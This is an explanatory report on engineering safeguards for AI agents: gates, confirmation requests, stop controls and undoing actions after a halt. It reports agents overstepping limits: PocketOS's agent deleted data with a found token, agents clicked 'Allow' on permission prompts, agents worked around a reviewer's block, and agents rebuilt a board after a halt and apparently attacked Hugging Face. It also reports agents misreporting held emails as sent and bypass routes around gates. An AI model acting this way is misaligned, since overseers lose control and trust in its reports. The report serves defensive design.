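A gate can hold only the actions that pass through it, so it works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, a condition called complete mediation. A gate around an official delete tool would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which sent its own request to Railway with a token it had found.

The code that connects a Python tool to SoundGate is only 22 lines long, but a developer must add it to every tool that can cause an outside effect. If the developer forgets one, that tool bypasses SoundGate. Khan's stronger solution uses the operating system to let the tools' process connect only to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then gets an error when it tries to reach a mail server, so the developer finds the mistake the first time the tool runs. Khan tested this with all five Python frameworks, and the operating system blocked the forgotten tool's connection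 each time.

Blocking the network leaves other routes open. For example, a tool can write a file that another program picks up and sends. Khan got around SoundGate through a file, through a local connection to another program and through shared memory, then blocked all three routes. An agent that writes code needs to save files, so its operator has to allow one working folder and make sure no other program acts on what appears there.

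The network tests used scripts in place of the language model. A real agent usually reaches its model over the network, so the operator would have to run the tools separately from the part of the harness that contacts the model.

### Wrong labels

A gate that treats actions differently depends on correct labels, as the misclassified email tool showed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested other adapter mistakes, with 200 trials of each. Omitting a compensating action left 35 effects that Atomix could not undo. Listing too few of the resources that a tool touches led to 66 conflicts between agents. Listing too many caused no errors, but it can slow agents down by making them wait for unrelated work. A developer who is unsure should therefore list too many resources rather than too few.

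This gate can also fail to hold back automatic notifications. Atomix reserves the hotel room immediately because the agent can cancel the reservation, but many hotels email the guest as soon as they receive a booking.

### The moment of release

A stop and an approval can arrive at the same instant, but SoundGate handles only one request at a time. If it handles the stop first, it refuses the action. Otherwise, the action goes out.

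An early version of SoundGate let an agent submit a held action again and mark it as not needing approval. SoundGate would then release the action, and release it a second time if a manager later approved it. Khan found the fault by running thousands of random sequences of requests, and fixed it. Khan then used a program that tries every order in which two threads can reach SoundGate, and found no failures.

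An action's release also comes before its commit point. If the user presses stop after the release but before the tool has handed the email to the mail server, the email can still become an orphaned effect. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate cannot recall an action at this stage. A developer could have the email tool check for a stop again just before it sends the period that ends the message.

### Several irreversible actions

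Suppose a transaction pays a supplier and emails them a confirmation. Atomix holds both actions until the commit and then releases them one after the other. If the payment succeeds and the mail server is down, the agent has paid without confirming. If the email goes first and the payment fails, the supplier has a confirmation of a payment that never happened.

Atomix retries the failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went out and which did not. No gate can do much better on its own, because making both actions happen together would require the bank and the mail server to prepare their parts, wait for each other and then finish. Ordinary mail servers can't do this.

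Making the payment before sending the confirmation can limit the damage, because a missing confirmation is easy to send later. A stop between the two would still leave the task half finished, so whoever stops the agent needs to see Atomix's record.

### When the agent needs the real result

An agent whose email is waiting in a queue can usually carry on with other work. But if the gate holds its order for a courier, the agent has no tracking number to give the customer until the gate releases the order.

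The agents in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repair faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. An agent that changes a setting has to see how the system responds before it can choose the next step, so CoAgent doesn't hold changes. It makes each change immediately, after saving a way to reverse it. If two agents' changes conflict, CoAgent can undo them and apply them again in the right order.

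On ten tasks in which agents competed for the same resources, CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working one at a time, with results within 5% of theirs. The method suits settings that an agent can change back, but not an email, which can't be undone, or a setting that cuts off a hospital's phones while the agent watches what happens.

A developer can sometimes split a task so that the agent learns what it needs before it commits to anything. The agent could ask the courier for a price and a delivery date, finish the rest of its work and place the order last. The customer's tracking number would then go out in a second transaction.

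The agent may also misreport a held action. It might see the status "queued" and still tell its user "I've emailed the guests". If the user then stops the agent, the gate discards the emails and the guests never receive them. The harness should show the user which held actions the gate discarded, so that the agent's last message isn't the only record.

### What waiting costs

The gates themselves add little delay. Atomix adds about 8 millionths of a second to each step. In 20 customer-service conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate typically added about a thousandth of a second to each change, and it refused no legitimate changes.

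Waiting for approval can make a task take longer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when every request for approval was granted. When the requests were refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended early.

A hold window can delay a task by more than the length of the window. If an agent has ten actions to take and each depends on the result of the one before, a 30-second hold on each action adds five minutes. If the actions are independent, they can all wait at the same time, and the last one is only 30 seconds late.

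Some messages lose their value if they are delayed. A login code may expire within minutes, and a warning about a gas leak should not wait at all. An operator can set a different hold time for each kind of message, such as 30 seconds for ordinary email. A newsletter to 10,000 customers can wait an hour, because few of them would notice the delay and a mistake would reach them all.

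## When does asking a person to confirm work?

A confirmation gate helps only if its request reaches a person who understands it and is prepared to refuse.

### Three things called confirmation

An agent that "asks before it acts" may work in any of three ways. Its instructions may tell it to ask. The model may ask because its developer trained it to. Or the harness may hold the action until somebody answers, whatever the model does.

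| Kind of confirmation | If the instruction gets lost | If the model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The agent may act without asking | The action goes ahead |
| Question the model chooses to ask | The model may still ask | The action goes ahead |
| Gate in the harness | The gate still holds the action | The gate still holds the action |

Yue's condition to OpenClaw was only an instruction in the prompt, but such instructions do have some effect. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Adding one sentence that told a model to check for anything that would make an action unsafe cut the rate of harmful actions from 77.6% to 55.5%, or from 50.0% to 28.3% when the model reasoned before acting. The sentence was a general warning, not a rule about asking for confirmation, but such a rule also depends on the model following it.

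A confirmation request from the harness must also reach a person, because an agent that controls a phone's screen can press the "Allow" button itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models with a permission pop-up during a calendar task. GPT pressed "Allow" in 7 of 14 trials, Doubao in 9, Qwen in 13 and Gemini in all 14. The harness should therefore send its requests somewhere the agent can't click, such as a separate phone that only the user controls.

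### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation and also gives them a confirmation policy, a written list of actions that need the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the policy is in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. It should be harder to lose there than in a chat message like Yue's, but it still works only if the model follows it.

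OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it. It asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI believes the 91.0% understates the true rate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 94% overall, 100% for financial transactions and 98% for high-stakes messages. At 94%, an agent would fail to ask before about three of every 50 actions that need approval.

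Small differences between these scores may mean little, since OpenAI first reported 94% for a version of Operator, an earlier agent, and later 92.1% for what appears to be the same version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports worse results on a harder test, which used simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions, confusing permissions and files that are easy to mix up. The table shows how often two models caused harm, with and without the confirmation policy.

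| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but made much less difference to Astra, which already caused less harm without it. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a perfect score for asking before payments in an easier test doesn't justify leaving out the gate.

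A model can also ask too often. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely than they may expect to stop and ask a question when the answer could change the result. A user who leaves an agent to work alone may return to find that it stopped soon after they left and has been waiting for an answer.

### When current products ask

ChatGPT sorts actions by risk when it uses a connected app such as email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: ask before everything, ask before any change, ask only before riskier actions, and never ask. Sending a message, deleting a file, buying something and changing who has access can count as riskier. ChatGPT may refuse some of these actions instead of asking.

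OpenAI also offers agents that companies set up for their staff. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need a person's approval for any action that changes something, but an agent's author can relax this requirement.

The French company Mistral has a simpler rule for its agent, Work, which stops before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system (Mistral's *Safety and approvals*). The user can approve the one action or choose "Always allow" for the rest of the session. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a harmless first email also approves later ones in that session without seeing them.

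Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Since August 2026, new sessions on personal and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second program, called a classifier, checks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action.

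Auto mode is a gate in the harness, but it is mostly not a confirmation gate, because a program makes the decision.

Most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, but Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft Agent Framework can explain why an action is risky when they ask for approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs.

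### What people do with the requests

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they notice a dangerous request.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier let through, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

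Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit may explain that drop, but it can't explain why testers failed to refuse about five out of six dangerous commands early on.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. People might be more careful with their own files, but probably not enough to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

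Many users avoid confirmation requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of the rules let any Python program run, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

Some reports of real damage also involve confirmation requests that users skipped or didn't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file it runs may contain harmful commands.

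The same trend is milder in slower forms of review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but they may also have learned which changes were safe, or the code may have improved.

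None of this is unique to AI agents. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 on older software. That research found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent forms that looked familiar.

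### What a request has to show

Hossain and colleagues tested whether confirmation works better when the user has better information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so a request that shows only those two details gives the user no reason to refuse.

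The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of request. Each volunteer judged six safe actions and six unsafe ones.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
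| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the user learns from the combined statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user still has to compare this with the original instruction, because the statement doesn't identify it as a violation.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the combined statement, is less certain. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. The study was small, with 20 people per group, and had no preregistered analysis.

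Even with the shortest request, volunteers here refused 45% of unsafe actions, a better result than in Anthropic's experiment. But reviewing was their only task, and half of the actions they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones while doing other work is likely to do worse.

A useful request for confirmation of an irreversible action might look like the one below. It uses the earlier example of a company whose agent is about to pay a removal firm's invoice meant for somebody else.

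| What to show | The removal firm's invoice |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The firm's name and account number, and that the company has never paid it before |
| Amount | $6,000 |
| Exact content | The invoice itself, with the other company's name on it |
| What can be undone | The bank can't simply take a wire back once the firm's bank has accepted it |
| What has already happened | The agent has emailed the firm to say that the money is coming |
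| The original instruction | "Pay our outstanding bills" |

The harness should take these facts from its own records and the original documents. If it uses a summary from the model instead, any mistake the model made in reading the invoice will reappear in the request. The person needs the line on what has already happened because refusing the payment won't recall the email, and other actions in the same run may go ahead while the person decides.

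Good requests take time to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes a day, and few people would keep that up. An operator therefore has to choose between asking briefly about everything and asking properly about a few actions, and the second is better for actions that nobody can undo. Similarly, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier check all his own coding work, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

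### Approving several actions at once

An agent can ask less often if a person approves a whole plan at once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, so people seem to take plans more seriously. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but a user who asks for a different plan has at least read the first one.

A plan leaves out details, so someone who approves "clear out old mail" has not seen which messages the agent will delete. Before irreversible actions, the harness should turn the plan into a list of exact tool calls and ask the person to confirm the list.

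Suppose an agent requests approval to pay 40 suppliers a total of $31,200. If the payments are listed alphabetically, the person reviewing them could miss a wrong one in row 31. The request should put new recipients and unusual amounts at the top, and let the person remove one payment while approving the rest. The gate should then release only the payments on the approved list. A 41st payment would need a new approval.

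### Changes after the approval

An approval is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the person reviewed and check again if those details change. A harness can do this in three steps:

1. It saves the exact tool call, including the contents of any attached file, and shows that version to the person.
2. When the person approves, it records the approval for that version only, for a single use and with an expiry time.
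3. Just before release, it compares the action with the saved version, and asks again if anything differs.

The contents matter because a file can change while its name stays the same. If a person approves sending report.csv at 10:00 and the agent rewrites the file at 10:05, a check of the name alone would let the agent send the new version.

The situation can also change while the action stays the same. A payment approved on Friday may be wrong on Monday if somebody paid the bill over the weekend. The harness can check for some of these changes, for example by looking up whether the invoice is still open.

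An approval should end with the task it was for, because agents that run for a long time have particular trouble keeping track of what a user has allowed. OpenAI tested this with its always-on agents, called dots, which carry out one task after another and follow up by email and chat. When the researchers changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through, it handled 45 of 49 cases correctly, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In a harder test, the limits changed from task to task and the dot often had to work them out from context. It overstepped them moderately in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten, though never with severe consequences.

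### After a refusal

A refused agent may try to reach the same goal another way. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a second model to review risky commands. In a test that began just after this reviewer had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, and Astra in none. When the obstacle was an error message or a warning from the system they were working in, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

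A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object to deleting that folder or to deleting anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the user rules out deletion, the gate should block every delete command for the rest of the task, so that the user doesn't have to recognise the next attempt.

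### Approval or a timed hold

Approval and a timed hold differ most when nobody responds. An approval gate continues to block the action, while a timed hold releases it when the window ends.

A timed hold needs a person who looks at the queue:

*share of bad actions stopped = chance that somebody looks in time × chance that they spot the problem*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person looks at 20% of held emails in time and spots half of the bad ones among them. The hold then stops 10% of the bad emails. If the harness required approval for every email and the person still spotted half, it would stop 50%. But if the constant requests made the person less attentive and they spotted only 5%, as in the later part of Anthropic's sessions, approval would stop fewer bad emails than the hold and take far more of the person's time. None of the studies above tested a timed hold.

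The choice depends on which mistake is worse, letting a bad action out or keeping a good one in.

| Action | Better rule | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | Approval | The bill stays unpaid, perhaps with a late fee |
| Send confidential files to a client | Approval | The client waits |
| Tell a colleague "See you at three" | A hold of 30 seconds | The message goes out |
| Move old files to the trash | No wait, because the trash keeps them for a while | The files stay in the trash until the time limit passes |
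| Renew a web address that expires tonight | Approval in advance, up to a set price | The agent renews it |

A harness can also detect that the user has left. ChatGPT agent launched in 2025 with a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking. According to OpenAI, the agent paused if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. This protects against a model that fails to ask for confirmation, because the agent can't do much while nobody is watching. It also removes much of the convenience of having an agent, and it would make no sense for a dot that is supposed to work overnight.

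Confirmation requests pile up when an agent works while its user is away. If an agent asks 60 questions over a weekend, a user who faces them all on Monday morning is likely to approve them quickly. The harness should drop requests that are no longer relevant, group similar ones and put those for irreversible actions first. A request that reaches its deadline without an answer should count as refused, and the agent should tell the user what it left undone.

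## What makes a stopped agent safely halted?

A stopped agent is safely halted once nothing it started can still act and someone knows the outcome of everything it did. Killing the process alone achieves neither, because it ends the agent's loop but leaves queued messages, unanswered requests and finished actions for a person to deal with.

### Listing what the agent did

Suppose an agent is organising a training day for a small company. The office manager notices that the agent has the wrong date and stops it. Before she repairs anything, she needs a list that puts each of the agent's actions in one of five states.

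| Action | State | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the training day on the company's website | Never sent | Nothing |
| Invite 15 of the 40 guests | Held in the email queue | Discard the invitations |
| Invite the other 25 guests | Committed | Send a correction |
| Book a room and order lunch | Committed | Cancel both, or move them to the right date |
| Book a different room by mistake, then cancel it | Compensated | Check that the refund arrived |
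| Pay the trainer's $800 deposit | Unknown | Find out whether the payment went through |

An action's status is unknown if the harness dispatched it and nobody can tell whether it reached its commit point. Without the last row, the manager might correct the invitations and forget about the deposit.

Actions still on hold when an agent is stopped can run later. The queue may keep releasing them, and an approval request may still be open on someone's screen. Joshi describes a fault in which a person clicks "Allow" after the stop and the step runs. A stop should therefore withdraw every open request.

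Most of a committed action's effect can also come later. If the agent has used a mailing service to schedule a reminder to all 40 guests for the day before the event, the log shows a success, but the reminder will still go out weeks later unless somebody cancels it with the service.

The manager should take the list from the harness's log, not from the model's account of what it did, which can be wrong, as Lemkin's and Crane's agents were about their deleted databases. Under Joshi's rule, the harness records an action with outside effects before starting the tool, and records the result before showing it to anyone. After a stop, a missing entry then means that the harness never sent the action. An entry with a result shows how the action ended, and if an entry has no result, the outcome is unknown. If the harness wrote entries only afterwards, it could send a payment and crash before recording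 it.

After a crash interrupts an action, Joshi's own harness sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating." It sends the same message for actions that never started, which is inaccurate but cautious. The log survives if the process is killed but may not survive a power cut, because the harness passes each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk.

A harness can also record the wrong outcome. In three runs, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command from the keyboard. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. The harness should have reported "unknown" until the command ended.

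### A payment with no reply

It is unknown whether the trainer's deposit was paid, because a reply got lost. Suppose the harness sends the payment request at 14:00:00 and the payment service pays at 14:00:02. The office's internet connection drops at 14:00:03, before the receipt arrives, and the manager presses stop at 14:00:05. The harness has received no reply, and it would also have received none if the request had never reached the service.

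Extra confirmations don't remove the uncertainty. If the harness confirmed every receipt, that confirmation could get lost too, and the payment service could not determine whether the receipt had arrived. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem, after two generals who must agree on a time to attack but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture.

Guessing is risky either way. If the manager assumes the payment failed, the company may never ask for its $800 back. If she then pays a new deposit for the right date, the trainer may end up with $1,600.

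Many payment services have two features that settle the question. The first, the idempotency key, stops a repeated request from moving more money, much as SoundGate's keys prevent duplicate actions. The harness gives each intended payment a unique key, saves the key in its log and sends it with the request. The service stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of paying again.

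The second feature is the status query, which looks up what happened to the payment with that code without requesting a new payment. The table shows what the manager would get from each approach.

| What happened to the first request | Pay again with a new key | Pay again with the same key | Status query |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $800 paid | $800 paid | "Not found" |
| The service is still processing it | Probably $1,600 paid | $800 paid at most | "Pending" |
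| The service refused it | A new attempt, which may succeed | Nothing paid | "Refused" |
| The service paid, and the reply got lost | $1,600 paid | $800 paid, with the original receipt | "Paid" |

After a crash, the harness should repeat the request with the same key, because the company still wants to pay and the key prevents a second payment. After a stop, the manager needs the status query instead, because if the first request never arrived, repeating it would make the payment she was trying to prevent.

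Even then, "not found" may be premature, because the request could still be waiting between the harness and the service. If the request has an expiry time, the manager can ask again after that time and rely on the answer. Otherwise, if the service allows it, she can ask it to cancel any payment with that key, so that it refuses the request if it arrives late.

Some services also delete keys after a day or so, so a harness that repeats Friday's request on Monday may pay twice even with the same key. Many tools offer neither keys nor status queries. Somebody then has to look for the effect, for example by checking the bank statement or phoning the trainer.

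In this case the query returns "paid". The deposit moves from unknown to committed, and the manager can ask the trainer for a refund.

### Undoing a chain of actions

The manager now has several committed actions to undo, and some depend on others. Database researchers worked out an order for undoing such actions in the 1980s. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with transactions that take hours or days, such as processing claims at an insurance company. A transaction that holds its data for that long makes shorter jobs wait.

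Their solution was to split the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Other jobs can run between the steps. Each step has a compensating transaction, and the database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or the compensating transactions amend the part that has already run. If *T1*, *T2* and so on are the steps, and *C1*, *C2* and so on compensate for them, a saga that fails after step *j* runs like this:

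*T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1*

An agent's tools usually belong to different companies, so no single database can cancel the whole job. Programmers have adapted sagas to this situation. Each step commits in its own system, and the compensating actions still run in reverse order, according to *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a glossary entry from the data company Tacnode.

The training-day agent booked the room, ordered lunch to be delivered there and then invited the guests. To undo these actions in reverse order, the manager writes to the guests, then cancels the lunch and finally the room. If she cancelled the room first and then had to leave, a caterer could turn up with lunch for 40 at a room that another company was using. Later actions often rely on earlier ones, so undoing the latest first avoids such mismatches.

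Independent actions can be taken in any order, and a deadline may matter more than the sequence. If it is 5:50 pm and the room becomes non-refundable at 6 pm, the manager should cancel the room first.

Sometimes finishing the job does less harm than undoing it. If somebody stops an agent after it has paid 20 of a company's 40 employees, the company should normally check the amounts and pay the other 20, not ask the first 20 to return their wages.

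### Where compensation falls short

Compensation can fail. The caterer may already have bought the food and refuse to cancel, so the guests have been told but the lunch is still coming. A program can retry when a server is down, but it cannot persuade the caterer to cancel. A person has to decide whether to pay for the lunch anyway and perhaps give it to the staff.

The outcome of a compensating action can also be unknown, because its reply can get lost. Each compensating action needs its own idempotency key, or a program that retries a refund may pay the money back twice.

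Other people may act before the compensation runs. Each step of a saga becomes visible as soon as it commits, which may be long before the saga ends. A guest might buy a non-refundable train ticket an hour after getting the invitation. Another company might see that the room is taken and book elsewhere. Cancelling the booking frees the room, but it doesn't refund the ticket or bring the other company back.

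The compensating action may itself be irreversible. If an agent emails guests the wrong date and a manager sends a correction with another wrong date, she can't unsend that email either. A correction can also spread the harm. Suppose an agent emails a salary file to all staff, and the company then asks everyone to ignore "the salary file". People who hadn't opened the attachment now know it contains salaries. The company should first delete whatever copies it can, then refer to the file without revealing what is in it.

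Somebody in a hurry is therefore about to take a new set of actions, several of them irreversible. Those actions should go through the same checks as the agent's original ones, including a confirmation gate for the irreversible ones.

### Who should do the repairs

The stopped agent has the details of the job, but it may also be the source of the error. In the smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the assistant kept the faulty schedule in its memory, so any repair it attempted would have been based on the same mistake. An agent that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page still has that instruction in its conversation.

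Ordinary code is better for the routine part of undoing an agent's actions. The developer who connects a booking tool to the agent usually knows how to cancel a booking, and can write and test that compensating action in advance. A person can then decide which compensations to run and handle the cases the code doesn't cover.

A second agent could help, for example by drafting 25 corrections. It should work from the log and the original documents, because it may repeat the first agent's error if it starts from that agent's notes. Chang and Geng built SagaLLM in 2025 for planning with several agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM combines automatic compensation with separate agents that check the work.

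Whoever makes the repairs also needs permission to make them. If the manager stops the agent by revoking all its access, nobody may be able to cancel its bookings through the same account. A company can avoid this by keeping a second account that can cancel bookings but not make them.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state does not replace repair, because the agent may repeat what it has already done. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and others that found the restored agent may also reuse a one-time approval. The harness can prevent both problems by recording each outside effect and giving the restored agent the recorded result.

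### How rarely systems offer rollback

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, mostly on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offer any mechanism for rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. None reports how often recovery succeeds after something goes wrong, or what resources it takes.

Even the count of 27 overstates what an operator could use after a stop, because it combines reverting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing effects in the outside world. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three, but Ding and colleagues don't count it separately.

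The exact number is also uncertain. When a second person independently classified a sample, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and recovery, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the low count. The share of works offering rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. These are mainly research papers, so the figures don't show how many commercial agents can undo their actions.

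### What halting did at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can remain after an operator halts its agents. OpenAI had already halted its experiments and wiped the agents' message board, but new agents built another one. The first agents had legitimate credentials for the shared repository they used as a board. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged this use, according to Zhan and colleagues, but its significance wasn't apparent at the time and the run continued.

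On the new board, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before the attack. Judging by this account, OpenAI had removed the agents and their messages but not the shared access that made the board possible. It would have had to remove that access too before starting new agents.

The second halt came after the damage. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Containing the agents could prevent another attack, but Hugging Face still had a break-in to investigate. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

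### The "safe state" in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a stop control for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. An agent that sorts somebody's inbox probably wouldn't qualify as high-risk. Under Article 14(4)(e), in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

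This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed it in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 14 does not define "safe state". Engineers have long used the term, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. The designer still has to work out which state that is. Depending on the machine, it may mean standing still, landing or continuing to cool a reactor.

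A European standard may make the phrase more precise. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, announces a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, whose public comment period ends on 7 October 2026. DIN says the draft covers terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors. Its wording can still change.

A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as one of its running examples. A pump that keeps delivering the wrong dose is dangerous, but switching it off leaves the patient without insulin, which can become dangerous within hours. A safe state might be a fixed dose set by a doctor, with an alarm that tells the patient to get help.

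Stopping a software agent can leave its duties unattended. If somebody stops a customer-service agent in the middle of 30 conversations, 30 people are left waiting for replies. If an agent watches the temperature of a vaccine store, somebody else has to start watching when it stops. A sensible reading of "safe state" would therefore require that no queued action can still go out, that somebody is checking any actions whose status is unknown, and that a person or another system has taken over any duty that cannot wait.

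### Does a stop button give real control?

Critics argue that a stop button gives people only nominal control over a fast agent, because the agent finishes before the person with authority to stop it can act. At PocketOS, for example, no button would have helped once the agent had sent its delete request. The button may even do harm, because a company may give an agent wider permissions on the grounds that somebody can always stop it, and then blame that person when the stop comes too late. People are also poor at spotting when to intervene, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed.

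Much harm builds up over time, so a stop can still limit the rest. In the overnight email example, stopping the agent after one hour instead of eight prevents 50,400 emails, though 7,200 have already gone out. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, long enough for a stop to matter. The main problem there seems to have been that nobody understood what the agents were doing, which a faster stop button would not have fixed.

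A stop is also more useful with a gate, because it can then discard the actions still waiting. Without a stop, the agent keeps adding actions to the gate's queue, and somebody has to reject them one at a time.

The critics are right that a stop button can't prevent harm done by a single call, and that only a gate or narrower permissions would help there. That is a good reason to combine the button with other safeguards rather than leave it out.

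The legal text supports this second view. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and stopping it is only one of five abilities that overseers must have. They must also be able to understand the system well enough to notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or reverse what it produces. The measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a fast agent needs more of them than a slow one. AESIA similarly advises that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be. A company would therefore struggle to show that it complied if its only safeguard was a stop button that nobody could press in time.

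However, the text does not require a stop to undo anything. People must have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and although the text refers to reversing output, a sent email cannot be unsent. A recruitment agent could come to a halt in a safe state after sending rejections to 25 candidates by mistake, and the company would still have to write to each of them.
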